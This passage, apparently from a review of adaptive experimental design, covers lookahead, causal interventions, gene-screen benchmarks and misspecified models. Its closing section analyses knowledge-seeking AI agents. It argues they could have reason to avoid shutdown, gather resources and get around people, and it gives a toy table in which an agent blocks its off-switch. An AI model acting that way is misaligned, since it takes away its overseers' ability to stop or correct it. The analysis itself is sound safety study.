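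The researchers tested this on the baskets of goods, with a cap on how much the baskets could change in total over the questionnaire. With the tighter cap, choosing one question at a time gained 5.26 nats and took 10 seconds to compute. Looking one question further ahead gained 7.03 nats in 19 seconds, while looking three questions ahead gained only 6.36 nats in 29 seconds. That drop could be chance, since the two uncertainty ranges overlap, but the researchers suggest that errors in the approximate posterior build up as the simulated future gets longer. Policies trained without the cap gained less than 5 nats.

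In a separate set of simulations, where the aim was to predict a function accurately, planning several measurements ahead clearly helped when the budget covered about ten measurements. When it covered about twenty, planning only one ahead did just as well, because the budget limit affected only the last few choices.

### Training language models to look ahead

A laboratory's options are often described in words, which the networks above cannot handle. Kriz and colleagues trained a small language model to ask informative questions in Twenty Questions. For every question the model asked, GPT-5 estimated how likely each answer was for each of 200 animals, and a program used those estimates to compute the question's expected gain. The model's reward was the expected gain of one question or the total over two or three.

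To check whether the two-step reward could teach planning at all, they built a task much like the switches. A patient has one of 32 diseases, and there are 24 tests for them, only eight of which work on any given patient. A separate test identifies those eight but reveals nothing about the disease. A model trained on one-step rewards started with a disease test, while a model trained on two-step rewards learned to first find out which tests worked. After one test, the two-step model had solved 3.1% of cases, compared with 5.2% for the one-step model. After five tests, it had solved 75.0%, compared with 30.2%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

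In ordinary Twenty Questions, training on multi-step rewards made little difference. Over three questions, the model trained on two-step rewards gained about 0.012 nats more per question than the one trained on one-step rewards. For comparison, the one-step model gained about 0.33 nats per question over full games. Training on three-step rewards helped slightly less than training on two-step rewards. After five questions, both multi-step models predicted the hidden object's properties better than the one-step model, by one to three percentage points, but this advantage was gone by the twentieth question.

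Most of the benefit came from training on information gain. The one-step model took 39 seconds to play a game, while a method that calculated the gain of each question during play took about 40 minutes and solved fewer games. A model trained on a list of only mammals did worse, even on mammals, than one trained on an equally long list of varied animals.

### A rule of thumb

Greedy design is a sensible default. Before relying on it, a researcher can list the experiments that reveal little by themselves, such as calibrations, controls and preparatory measurements, and check whether any of them would make a later experiment more informative. If none would, and the budget is not tight, choosing greedily and updating after every result should do nearly as well as planning ahead.

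If an experiment is useful mainly because it serves a later one, the simplest remedy is to list the two as a single item. When there are too many combinations to list, a program can look ahead just far enough to include the later benefit. Two steps were enough for the switches and for the disease tests. A trained policy is worth the effort when the same kind of experiment will run many times, or when the next choice is due within seconds. A laboratory that waits a day for each result has time for an hour of simulation before every choice. Looking further ahead than necessary takes more computing and adds modelling errors, and a long horizon also rewards a selector for anything that keeps later experiments possible.

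## Choosing interventions to learn causes

A selector that can only collect more of the same records gains little from planning ahead. Suppose the plant's logbook shows that the catalyst loses activity fastest in the weeks when the reactor runs hottest. Heat may be damaging the catalyst, the operators may be turning up the heat to compensate for a failing catalyst, or dirty feedstock may be both poisoning the catalyst and making the reactor run hot. Cooling the reactor would slow the loss of activity only if heat is causing it.

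A longer logbook may not show which of the three explanations is correct. If temperature and activity loss follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.8, each explanation can produce exactly that pattern. Every new week of records is then equally probable under all three, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged.

### Forcing a variable

An intervention is an experiment that sets a variable instead of only observing it. The chemist could toss a coin each week to decide whether to run the reactor hot or cool. The state of the catalyst and the feedstock can't affect the coin toss, so if activity still falls faster in the hot weeks, heat must be the cause.

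Suppose exactly one of the three explanations is true, each has a probability of 1/3, and the results have no noise. There are log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits to learn. With probability 1/3 the loss follows the temperature, which identifies the true explanation and gains all 1.585 bits. With probability 2/3 it doesn't, which leaves two equally likely explanations and gains 0.585 bits. The expected gain is 0.918 bits.

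In the second case, the chemist can set the other variable by loading fresh or worn pellets at random. If the temperature goes up whenever the pellets are worn, the operators are reacting to the catalyst. If it doesn't, the feedstock is the cause. The expected number of experiments is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3.

This short plan depends on the assumption that only one explanation is true. In a real plant, heat could damage the catalyst while the operators raise the temperature to compensate. The chemist would see the loss follow the temperature, stop after one experiment, and never find out about the loop.

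### Causal graphs

A causal graph shows each variable as a point and each direct cause as an arrow. Most methods consider only graphs without loops, called directed acyclic graphs. There are 25 such graphs for three variables and more than 4 billion billion for ten.

Observation can rule out many possible causal structures. Suppose a biologist measures the activity of three genes, A, B and C, in thousands of cells. If A drives B and B drives C, then A and C rise and fall together, but the link vanishes among cells with the same level of B. The same pattern appears if C drives B and B drives A, or if B drives both A and C. But if A and C each drive B, they are unrelated overall and become related among cells with the same level of B, because a cell with high B and low A probably has high C.

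Graphs that imply the same pattern form a Markov equivalence class, and observation alone can't tell them apart without further assumptions about how the variables affect each other. The 25 graphs fall into 11 classes, the largest with six members. If all 25 were equally likely, perfect observation would give 3.21 of the 4.64 bits needed to identify the right one, leaving an average of 1.43 for interventions.

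The choice of target then affects how much the biologist learns. The biologist could force B to separate the three graphs that share the first pattern. If only C responds, A drives B and B drives C. If only A responds, C drives B and B drives A. If both respond, B drives both. This one experiment gives all 1.585 bits. Forcing A gives only 0.918 bits on average, because A drives nothing in two of the three graphs and the experiment can't tell those two apart.

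Forcing a variable also hides what normally drives it. When the biologist sets B, A can no longer affect it, so the forced cells can't show whether A drives B or is unrelated to it. The earlier observations supply that part of the answer.

### How many interventions it takes

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculated how many experiments it takes to find the whole causal graph for N variables. Forcing one variable at a time takes N − 1 experiments in the worst case, even if each experiment is chosen using the results of earlier ones. A laboratory that can force any number of variables at once, each at random and independently, needs log₂ N + 1 experiments, rounded down. One that can force at most k at once, where k is less than half of N, needs (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂ k.

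| Variables | One at a time | Up to 16 at once | Any number at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 191 | 11 |
| 20,000 (roughly the human genes) | 19,999 | 3,749 | 15 |

Testing many pairs of variables together reduces the number of experiments needed. Eight variables, for example, can be numbered in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment forces every variable whose first digit is 1, and the next two do the same for the second and third digits. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for each pair, at least one experiment forces only one of the two variables and shows whether it drives the other. If it doesn't, the arrow may point the other way or there may be no arrow. To tell which, each pair also needs an experiment that forces neither variable or only the other one. Variable 111 is forced in all three experiments, so its pairs need a fourth experiment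 with no forcing.

These numbers assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops, no bias in which samples the laboratory keeps, and enough data to detect every dependence without error. They are for the worst case, in which an arrow joins every pair of variables, so a graph with few arrows may take far fewer experiments. Each of the 15 experiments for the human genome would force about half the genes at once, which a cell would probably not survive.

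Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that when some causes are hidden, N experiments that each intervene on one variable are always enough to find the causal relations among N observed variables. This is consistent with the plant example, where two variables needed at most two experiments.

### Choosing the target and the dose

Bayesian methods use a probability for each graph to choose which variable a laboratory should force next, which can't be worked out from worst-case numbers. There are too many graphs to list, so the software draws a sample of graphs that fit the data. Each graph predicts what every possible intervention would do, and the interventions on which the predictions disagree most, allowing for noise, have the highest expected information gain. The laboratory runs the best one, adds the result to the data and draws a new sample. *Causal Discovery and Optimal Experimental Design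 for Genome-Scale Biological Network Recovery* (2023) describes this loop. The sampled graphs serve as the predictor, and the rule for picking an intervention is the selector.

Zemplenyi and Miller (2021), in *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure*, avoid much of the computation by scoring interventions from simple summaries of the current posterior instead of recomputing the posterior for every possible result.

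The strength of an intervention matters as well as its target. Suppose two graphs are equally likely. In one, Y rises by 0.5 for each unit added to X, and in the other X has no effect on Y. In both, other factors make Y vary with a standard deviation of 1. Setting X to its usual level gives 0 bits of expected information about which graph is correct, because both predict the same result. Adding one unit gives 0.04 bits, two units 0.16 and four units 0.49. A very high dose may have other effects, such as poisoning a cell, so somebody still has to set a limit.

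*Interventions, Where and How?* (2022) describes a program that chooses both which variable to change and what value, or dose, to set it to. On simulated graphs with 50 variables, it recovered the causal structure better than random choice and earlier methods. Choosing the dose by information gain worked better than always setting the variable to zero, which in turn worked better than picking doses at random from the usual range. On simulated networks of 50 genes, where the only dose was a complete knockout, the program did significantly better than random choice for two networks of the bacterium *E. coli*, but random choice was competitive overall. Each batch had ten knockouts, so random choice soon covered most of the genes, which perhaps left little room for improvement.

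A laboratory may not need to learn the whole causal graph. *Active Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022) presents a method for choosing interventions based on what they reveal about a specific causal question. The plant manager, for example, only wants to know whether cooling the reactor will help. There are 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the answer, and the coin-toss experiment removes all of it.

### Recovering gene networks

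Biologists can use CRISPR to reduce, or knock down, the activity of a chosen gene. In a method called Perturb-seq, they knock down many genes in one experiment, usually one per cell, and then measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell.

*CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) uses two such datasets to test programs that infer causal graphs. Each has about 163,000 human cells. One covers knockdowns of 622 genes in a leukaemia cell line, and the other covers knockdowns of 383 genes in a retinal cell line. Nobody knows the true graphs, so the benchmark mainly checks, in held-out cells, whether knocking down a gene changes the expression of the genes it is supposed to drive. With this check, it is hard to tell a direct effect from one that passes through other genes.

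Programs that used the knockdown data did no better than programs that used only the undisturbed cells, although they do better on simulated data. The benchmark had already dropped knockdowns that failed or had little effect, so obvious laboratory failures can't explain this. The software was part of the problem, since *The CausalBench challenge* (2023) reports that four methods submitted to a later contest did improve as they received more knockdown data.

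The signals are also weak given how many possible arrows must be tested. With 622 genes there are 386,262 ordered pairs, so even if no arrows existed, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce about 19,300 false ones. Each knockdown has around 240 cells, so avoiding nearly all of these would mean ignoring any shift smaller than about a third of a standard deviation.

These benchmarks score graphs inferred from a fixed set of knockdowns and don't test how well a program picks the next knockdown. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) finds that researchers studying how cells switch genes on and off still choose interventions largely for convenience or ease of interpretation, rather than by estimated information gain.

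### Finding the genes behind one trait

Methods for choosing the next gene have been tested more on a narrower question, which is finding the genes that, when disturbed, most change a single trait, such as how much of the immune signal interleukin-2 a T cell produces. Each of these genes, called hits, is a cause of the trait, though its effect may pass through other genes. The benchmarks use data from finished experiments, so when a program requests a gene, it receives the result already recorded.

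Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Acquisition Functions*, compared their program, TDAL, with 11 other methods on eight such screens. TDAL predicts each candidate's probability of being a hit, defined as being in the top 5% of candidates, then learns during the screen how to adjust those scores. The program received a description of the genes. The last column shows how much more common hits were among the ten candidates nearest to a hit in that description than among all candidates.

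| Screen | Candidates | Tests | Hits, random choice | Hits, TDAL | Clustering of hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural killer cells attacking cancer cells | 17,533 genes | 2,048 | 103 | 109 | 0.83 |
| Gene interactions in cancer cells | 11,067 pairs | 2,048 | 99 | 160 | 1.51 |
| Gene interactions in yeast | 214,642 triples | 52,224 | 2,603 | 4,141 | 1.76 |
| Interleukin-2 in T cells | 17,470 genes | 2,048 | 102 | 367 | 3.58 |
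| Growth of leukaemia cells | 143,345 pairs | 26,624 | 1,313 | 6,765 | 6.27 |

The margin over random choice depends mostly on how tightly the hits cluster (last column), because when they cluster, finding one helps locate others. In the natural killer screen they don't cluster, and nine established methods averaged 6% fewer hits than random choice. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations that kept the same results but moved the hits closer together, which raised TDAL from 1.04 to 2.26 times as many hits as random choice. In the most clustered simulation, a rule that always tested the most uncertain genes found 0.7% of the hits, compared with 10.7% for random choice, so testing where the model is unsure can be a very poor way to find hits.

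A much simpler rule, which always tests the genes with the highest estimated probability of being hits, came close to TDAL. The simpler rule found more hits on three of the eight screens, including 187 to TDAL's 160 on interactions in cancer cells. Planning ahead also added little. TDAL counts part of the value of later discoveries when it scores a batch, and removing this feature on four screens reduced the average number of hits by 0.1% to 4%. Counting later discoveries in full gave worse results than ignoring them.

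In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,389 CRISPR screens, trained a program called AssayFormer on 1,349 of them, and tested it on 20 more recent ones. Each method could test ten batches of 100 genes, or about 5% of the candidates.

| Method | Hits relative to random choice |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated probability of a hit | 2.41 |
| BioBO, Bayesian optimisation with biological data | 2.59 |
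| Genes that were hits most often in past screens | 2.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 |
| AssayFormer | 4.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro for three batches, then AssayFormer | 5.67 |

Ranking genes by how often they had been hits before beat two methods designed for the task. But 99% of its hits were essential genes, which most cells need to survive, compared with 30% for the combined method. *BioDiscoveryAgent* (2024) points out that essential genes are likely to be hits in any screen, and that the response of other genes is often more useful to biologists.

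Gemini's score is hard to interpret. The test screens date from after 2021 and the model is much newer, so its training data may include some of the results. The score also depended mainly on the model's prior knowledge, since it fell only from 4.71 to 4.38 when the researchers withheld the results of earlier batches.

Older models made even less use of results. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) had language models choose five batches of 128 genes from each of five screens of over 18,000 genes, and scrambled the results in some runs. On the interleukin-2 screen, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59 hits with the true results and 58 with scrambled ones, compared with about 23 expected from random choice. The paper concludes that classical methods use results better. That is true for interleukin-2, where a Gaussian process, a standard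 statistical model, found 148 hits. On the other four screens, the Gaussian process found between 22 and 30, fewer than the 33 or so expected from random choice.

### Why simple baselines do well

A selector needs a predictor that can distinguish the effects of different interventions. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models that predict how gene activity changes after a knockdown, and none beat simple baselines. *Systema* compared three established models with the average activity of all perturbed cells on ten datasets, and the average did about as well. That average gives the same prediction for every new knockdown, so a selector could not use it to choose between genes.

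The scoring is part of the explanation. Many knockdowns probably disturb cells in similar ways, and the average captures that shared response. *Diversity by Design* (2025) also finds that when a dataset has few knockdowns, each one shifts the average towards its own effect, so the average appears to predict it. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reports that the larger models do better on some measures in newer benchmarks, and describes the question as open.

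Interventions in cells are also less precise than those in a reactor. CRISPR finds its target with a short guide molecule, which sometimes disturbs other genes too. Suppose that X and Y in the three-way case are genes, and that a guide for X also hits Y directly 20% of the time. Forcing X then gives 0.52 bits of information instead of 0.918, and if Y changes, the probability that X drives it is only 0.71. Repeating the experiment with the same guide would repeat the error, but if Y also changed with a second guide that had its own independent 20% risk, the probability would rise to 0.93.

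*Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026) lists unmeasured genes and the stage of a cell's division cycle among the hidden causes of the measurements, and warns that filtering out unhealthy cells can distort the results. For example, if losing a gene kills most cells, only unusual survivors are left to measure. Most methods also assume there are no feedback loops, which are common in biology. *SCOUT* (2026) allows both loops and unknown targets, but its test on real cells covered only 61 genes to keep the computing manageable.

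Cells can also make up for a lost gene. The yeast screen in the table of TDAL's results grew out of research on duplicate genes, where one copy can do the other's work. Knocking out either copy alone may change nothing, while knocking out both slows growth. A program that scores only single knockouts would have no reason to try either, just as the greedy program never read the first switch.

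## When a wrong model chooses its own data

A selector scores every experiment with the predictor's probabilities. If none of the predictor's hypotheses is true, a condition statisticians call misspecification, the experiments that would show this can score badly, and the laboratory may never run them. The error can persist even if the system has no goal of preserving it, so a predictor without goals is as exposed to this problem as any other.

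### Measuring a curve at its ends

Suppose y = x² for x between −1 and 1, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The predictor's model allows only straight lines, y = a + b × x, and starts with a standard deviation of 1 on both a and b. The selector always takes the measurement with the highest expected information gain.

The first measurement would yield 3.83 bits at either end of the range and 3.33 bits in the middle, because a reading far from the centre also gives information about the slope. The selector therefore measures at one end first and then at the other. After that, another reading at an end scores 0.50 bits and one in the middle scores 0.29. The scores shrink as readings accumulate, but they are always higher at the ends.

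The value of y is 1 at both ends, so the fitted line is flat at a height of 1. The table compares it with the line fitted to measurements spread evenly over the range. The last row is for 20 measurements.

| | Measured at the ends | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted line | y = 1 | y = 0.333 |
| Mean squared error over the whole range | 0.533 | 0.089 |
| Typical gap between the line and its own readings | 0.10 | 0.31 |
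| Claimed uncertainty at x = 0 | ±0.022 | ±0.022 |

No straight line can have an error below 0.089, so the choice of measurements made the error six times larger than it had to be. Nobody would notice, because the readings at the ends scatter around their line by 0.10 (third row), exactly the measurement error that the model assumes. The evenly spread readings miss their line by three times as much, which any routine check of the fit would detect.

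Both lines have the same claimed uncertainty, because in this kind of model it depends on where the measurements are taken and not on their values. After 20 readings at the ends, the model predicts 1 ± 0.022 at the centre, where the true value is 0. After 100 readings, it predicts 1 ± 0.01.

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* that, for all models of this type, the best sequence of experiments doesn't depend on the results. The selector could therefore choose every experiment before taking the first reading. Planning further ahead would not help, because the program only simulates straight lines.

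### Three sources of error

The 0.533 has two parts. The first, 0.089, arises because the set of hypotheses doesn't include the true one, and no amount of data will remove it. The other 0.444 arises because the sample doesn't represent the cases that matter, which here are the whole range from −1 to 1.

An unrepresentative sample does little harm by itself. If the model had been y = b × x², readings at the ends alone would have given b = 1 and the right answer everywhere. Rainforth and colleagues note that, in theory, a later Bayesian analysis with a correct model can safely reuse data from experiments that a wrong model chose. Those data may still be uninformative. A model that allowed any quadratic curve and was fitted only to readings at the two ends would predict about 0.5 ± 0.7 at the centre. That uncertainty is justified, but the laboratory has paid for readings that don't settle the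 value there.

The third source is a wrong model of the noise. Suppose the truth really were a constant 1, but a faulty sensor made 30% of the readings too low by an average of 0.6, so that the average reading was 0.82. After 20 readings, a model that assumes ordinary errors of 0.1 would give an estimate of 0.82 ± 0.022, which is wrong by eight times the stated uncertainty. The formula is right and the sample may be representative, so correcting either of the other faults would not help.

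*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2026) splits the prediction error into three terms. The first is the misfit of the best available hypothesis, and the second is the distance between that hypothesis and the fitted one. The third is positive when these two errors push predictions in the same direction and negative when they push in opposite directions. For the parabola, the terms are 0.089, 0.444 and 0. The third term is always zero in ordinary straight-line fitting, but it can be large with curved models, so a well-placed measurement may partly cancel the model's built-in error.

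### Beliefs that behaviour never tests

In 1993 the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine described a similar trap, which they called a self-confirming equilibrium. Everyone does what seems best given their beliefs, and those beliefs agree with everything they see, but the beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently. For example, a shopkeeper who is sure that a small price rise would drive away every customer never raises the price, and so never learns whether that is true.

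A later version, the Berk–Nash equilibrium of Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo (2016), is closer to the parabola example. Their players may have only wrong models to choose from, and each settles on the one that best fits the data that the player's own actions produce. For a selector that measures only at the ends, that model is the flat line at 1.

The two cases need different remedies. The shopkeeper avoids the experiment because it might cost money, so a shopkeeper with a little doubt and a long enough future would probably try it once. The selector is rewarded only for information, but it still avoids the middle because its model gives no probability to a curve. More patience wouldn't change that, so the doubt has to come from outside the model.

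### Simulated experiments with wrong models

Sloman and colleagues tested the effect on the same kind of problem. The true curve was a quadratic over the range 0 to 100, with randomly drawn constants, and each method made 100 measurements in each of 1,000 simulated experiments. They scored the fitted models on new cases drawn evenly from the range. When the model allowed quadratic or cubic curves, choosing by information gain reached the best possible score sooner than random choice did. When the model allowed only straight lines, data chosen by information gain gave worse predictions than random data. This gap grew with the mismatch between the model and the true curve.

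They then raised the noise that the model assumed from 100 to 1,000 while leaving the real noise unchanged, and the penalty disappeared. The improvement was almost identical when they kept the measurement places that the original model had chosen and changed only the analysis. So the extra assumed noise helped mainly by making the predictions vaguer, rather than by leading the model to choose better experiments. It also weakens every conclusion from the same data, including those that would have been right.

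Another test used choices between gambles, where psychologists already use such methods. The program could ask about 200 gambles, and it assumed that people follow expected utility theory, the textbook account in which a person weighs each payoff by its probability. When the simulated people did, adaptive questioning learned faster than random questioning and reached the same result. When they followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better, 100 adaptively chosen questions gave systematically worse predictions than 100 random ones. According to the paper, the fitted constants often stand for personal traits such as appetite for risk, so a bias in them could affect a treatment recommendation.

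All of this is simulation, and the penalty is not universal. Earlier work on active learning found cases where biased sampling did no harm.

### Designs that allow for error

One response, from Tang and colleagues, is to multiply an experiment's expected information gain by two factors. The first is higher for an experiment that makes the sample more like the cases that matter. The second is higher for an experiment where the current model's predictions are far from those of a rival model, which the program trains to fit the data so far but give different predictions.

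They compared this score with plain information gain and random choice in three simulations:

- fitting a straight line to a quadratic curve, with 10 measurements
- locating two hidden sources with 30 measurements, when the model had the strength of the signals and of the background wrong
- choosing 10 times for blood samples, when the model had the wrong account of how the body absorbs a drug

The full score gave the lowest prediction error in all three. In the last two, its samples were less representative than those of the other methods, which supports the idea that cancelling the model's error matters separately from how representative the samples are.

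These results depend on two settings that the user has to choose. With poor settings, the method did worse than random selection in all three problems (in the first, after the researchers made the true curve cubic). Tang and colleagues leave how to choose them for future work. This is a serious gap, because a laboratory that doesn't know the truth can't tell which settings work. Someone also has to say in advance which cases matter.

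*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) deals with wrong assumptions about noise instead. It replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss function that gives less weight to readings far from the model's predictions, and uses the same modified rule to score experiments. The table shows how far the final predictions were from the true distribution of results, where 0 is perfect. The last column combines the robust analysis with randomly chosen experiments. Half of the blood samples and 30% of the source measurements had faulty readings, which were too low.

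| Task | Condition | Standard design | Robust design | Random, robust analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 blood samples | Model correct | 0.111 | 0.348 | 0.432 |
| | Faulty readings | 0.516 | 0.367 | 0.424 |
| | Wrong noise | 0.237 | 0.204 | 0.280 |
| 30 source measurements | Model correct | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.050 |
| | Faulty readings | 0.124 | 0.039 | 0.065 |
| | Wrong noise | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.073 |

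With five samples, the robust method's predictions were three times as far from the truth as the standard method's when the model was correct. With 30 measurements, the robust method was almost as accurate as the standard one when the model was correct, and it cut the damage from faulty readings by two thirds. Much of the benefit comes from the robust analysis rather than the choice of experiments. For the blood samples with faulty readings, standard experiments with the robust analysis scored 0.399 (lower is better), compared with 0.516 for the standard method and 0.367 for the fully robust one.

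The comparison also depends on the measure of success. On those same blood samples, the robust method had a higher root mean square error than the standard one, 3.03 compared with 1.92. Barlas and colleagues put more weight on the distance between distributions, because root mean square error does not capture differences in the shape of the predictions. For the 30 source measurements, the robust method also took longer to compute, about 14 hours compared with 12.

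The study did not cover wrong formulas, and the method offers little protection against them. Readings at the ends of the parabola agree perfectly with the flat line, so the method has no reason to discount them. In the study's straight-line task, most of the methods, robust or not, chose points at the extremes of the range. A reading of 0 at the centre would look like a sensor fault. If the user set the program to start discounting readings about 0.3 from the prediction, it would give this one only 0.29 of the full weight, even though it is the best evidence against the formula.

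*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* criticises earlier methods for putting such loss-based updates into the information gain in an ad hoc way. It instead looks for the experiment that does best under the least favourable conditions.

### Safeguards and what they cost

A laboratory can also keep the score unchanged and add checks. The simplest is to choose some experiments at random, one of the remedies that Sloman and colleagues suggest. Suppose the selector in the parabola example places 16 of the 20 readings and the other four are placed at random. Each random reading has an 84% chance of landing where the true curve is more than 0.3 (three times the measurement error) below the flat line. The chance that all four miss that region is less than 0.1%.

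The random readings show that the model is wrong but do little to correct the fit. If the program simply adds them to the data, the line drops to about 0.87 and the mean squared error falls only from 0.533 to 0.373, so somebody still has to change the model.

If the true relationship had been a straight line, the laboratory would have needed about 23 readings instead of 20 to know the slope as precisely, because some of the readings were random. The height of the line would have been just as certain. The drawback is greater when random experiments are expensive, as they were for the yeast robot. Any random experiment should still come from the list of allowed experiments.

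The laboratory will notice the model's error only if somebody compares each new result with the prediction recorded before the run. This check is useless on experiments that the selector chose, because the flat line would always pass it at the ends. If the laboratory investigates every result more than two standard deviations from the prediction, 20 checks of a correct model will raise at least one false alarm 61% of the time. A limit of three standard deviations reduces that to 5%, but smaller errors go unnoticed.

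Repeating the same measurement a few times usually shows which assumption made a check fail. If five readings at the centre all come out within about 0.1 of 0, the noise is as assumed and the formula is wrong. If they scatter between −1 and 1, the noise model needs attention first.

#### Several kinds of model

Another safeguard is to give the selector rival families of models and have it choose experiments that help show which is right. Suppose straight lines and quadratic curves start out equally likely, with a prior standard deviation of 1 on every coefficient. After one reading of 1 at each end, their probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48. Another reading at an end would give almost no information about which family is right, while a reading at the centre would give about 0.56 bits. If the centre reading is 0, the probability of a straight line falls below one in a trillion. *LLM-AutoSciLab*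 relies on the same effect when it takes measurements where its candidate formulas disagree.

The extra families take more computing, and the selector uses some of its budget to tell them apart. A very flexible family, such as a Gaussian process, catches more kinds of error, but Sloman and colleagues note that its constants are harder to interpret. The families may also share a mistake. If both leave out the room's humidity, their predictions can agree everywhere and still be wrong.

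#### A hypothesis that none of the models is right

The last safeguard is to add "something else" to the list of hypotheses. In the catalyst example, the chemist could give it a probability of 0.10 and split the rest equally between the impurity and clumping. Because "something else" predicts nothing in particular, it gives each result of a yes-or-no test a probability of 0.5.

Suppose a film of carbon is the real cause. The activity holds steady on purified feedstock, and the microscope shows no enlarged particles. The impurity now has a probability of 0.90, clumping 0.03 and "something else" 0.06. Two ordinary results have lowered the probability of "something else", which includes the real cause, because a vague hypothesis loses probability whenever a specific one predicts correctly.

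Including "something else" improves the choice of the next test. The chemist could heat a used pellet in air and weigh it to see whether anything burns off. Under either named cause, a clear weight loss has a probability of only 0.02. If those are the only two hypotheses, the test scores 0 bits and no selector would choose it. Adding "something else" raises its score to 0.09 bits, compared with 0.03 for the run at a lower temperature. If the pellet loses weight, the probability of "something else" rises to 0.62, and the chemist knows to look for a new explanation.

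If the impurity is to blame, the test will probably show no loss, and the laboratory will have used a run to lower the probability of "something else" from 0.06 to 0.03. A larger problem is that the chemist made up both the 0.10 and the 0.5. If "something else" had started at 0.01, the burning test would have scored 0.01 bits and the cooler run 0.03, so the selector would not have chosen to burn off the carbon.

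## What an agent built to gain information would do

The selectors in the earlier examples choose from experiments that a person has allowed, and they stop when the budget runs out. A knowledge-seeking agent has neither limit. It acts on its own, and its only reward is what it learns about its environment. Such agents exist mainly as mathematical models, but they are the clearest test of whether curiosity alone could make a machine dangerous.

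Most of the theory starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's design for an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives simpler ones a higher prior, updates by Bayes' rule, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) explains that knowledge-seeking agents differ from this kind of agent only in what they count as reward.

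### Two rewards for learning

Such an agent gives each observation e an overall probability, ξ(e), which is the divisor in Bayes' rule.

In 2011 Laurent Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, introduced an agent that needs no teacher to hand out rewards. Its entropy-seeking form earns more for a less expected observation:

reward = −log₂ ξ(e)

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced it with an information-seeking agent, which earns the drop in its uncertainty about the hypotheses:

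reward = Ent(w) − Ent(w | e)

Here w stands for the probabilities of the hypotheses, and Ent is their entropy before and after the observation. Averaged over the possible observations, the entropy seeker's reward is the entropy of the observation, and the information seeker's reward is the expected information gain.

Suppose an agent can either watch a detuned television that shows one of 16 patterns at random or run test A from the earlier examples, which points to the right one of two hypotheses 90% of the time. The table gives the average reward in bits.

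| Agent | Watching the noise | First run of test A | Second run of test A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-seeking | 4 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Information-seeking | 0 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

The entropy seeker watches the television forever because the patterns never become easier to predict, while the information seeker ignores it because every hypothesis predicts the same noise. If the information seeker didn't know whether the screen showed noise or one fixed pattern, and thought the two equally likely, it would expect to gain 0.83 bits from the first frame. It would watch just long enough to find out, then leave.

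Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, ran small versions of these agents in a simulated 10-by-10 maze. The entropy seekers got stuck on a source of noise and stopped exploring, while the information seeker explored normally. Without noise, the two rewards have the same average, because all the uncertainty about an observation comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who began working on artificial curiosity around 1990, proposed rewarding a learner for compression progress, the number of bits it saves when it finds a shorter description of what it has already seen. A thousand frames of the detuned television take 4,000 bits to store, and learning can't shorten them, so the reward is zero. If the screen instead repeats a cycle of ten frames, a learner that notices this needs only about 40 bits plus a short rule. It receives a reward of nearly 3,960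 bits once, and no further reward after that. On noise, this reward behaves like the information seeker's. But compression progress measures the improvement of an actual program, which can improve by doing more computation on old data. An ideal Bayesian agent has already drawn every conclusion its data allow, so it needs a new observation.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorems concern asymptotic optimality, which an agent has if the gap between its expected reward and the most it could still get from its present position shrinks to zero over time. According to Aslanides, the entropy seekers have a strong form of this property in worlds without noise, and the information seeker is asymptotically optimal in general. Orseau and colleagues also show that the information seeker learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, which a reward-seeking agent may never learn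 to do.

These guarantees don't limit how long the learning takes. They also assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, the same assumption that made the straight-line model fail. Some questions stay open whatever the agent does. Aslanides gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green now but will turn blue after next Tuesday, which no observation before Tuesday can refute.

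### Staying on, gathering resources, avoiding people

A knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing more once people switch it off. Money, equipment and computing power would let it run more experiments, and people may refuse to allow some of them. The agent therefore seems to have a reason to stay on, collect resources and get around anyone who blocks its experiments, although nobody gave it those goals. This argument is informal, and a small example shows what it depends on.

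Suppose an agent built to gain information is in a maze with ten unexplored rooms. Visiting a room takes one step and gives it 1 bit of information. People will switch the agent off after five steps unless it spends one step blocking the switch, which gives it no information.

| Steps ahead that the agent counts | Leaves the switch alone | Blocks the switch first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 bits | 4 bits |
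| 6 | 5 bits | 5 bits |
| 10 | 5 bits | 9 bits |
| 11 or more | 5 bits | 10 bits |

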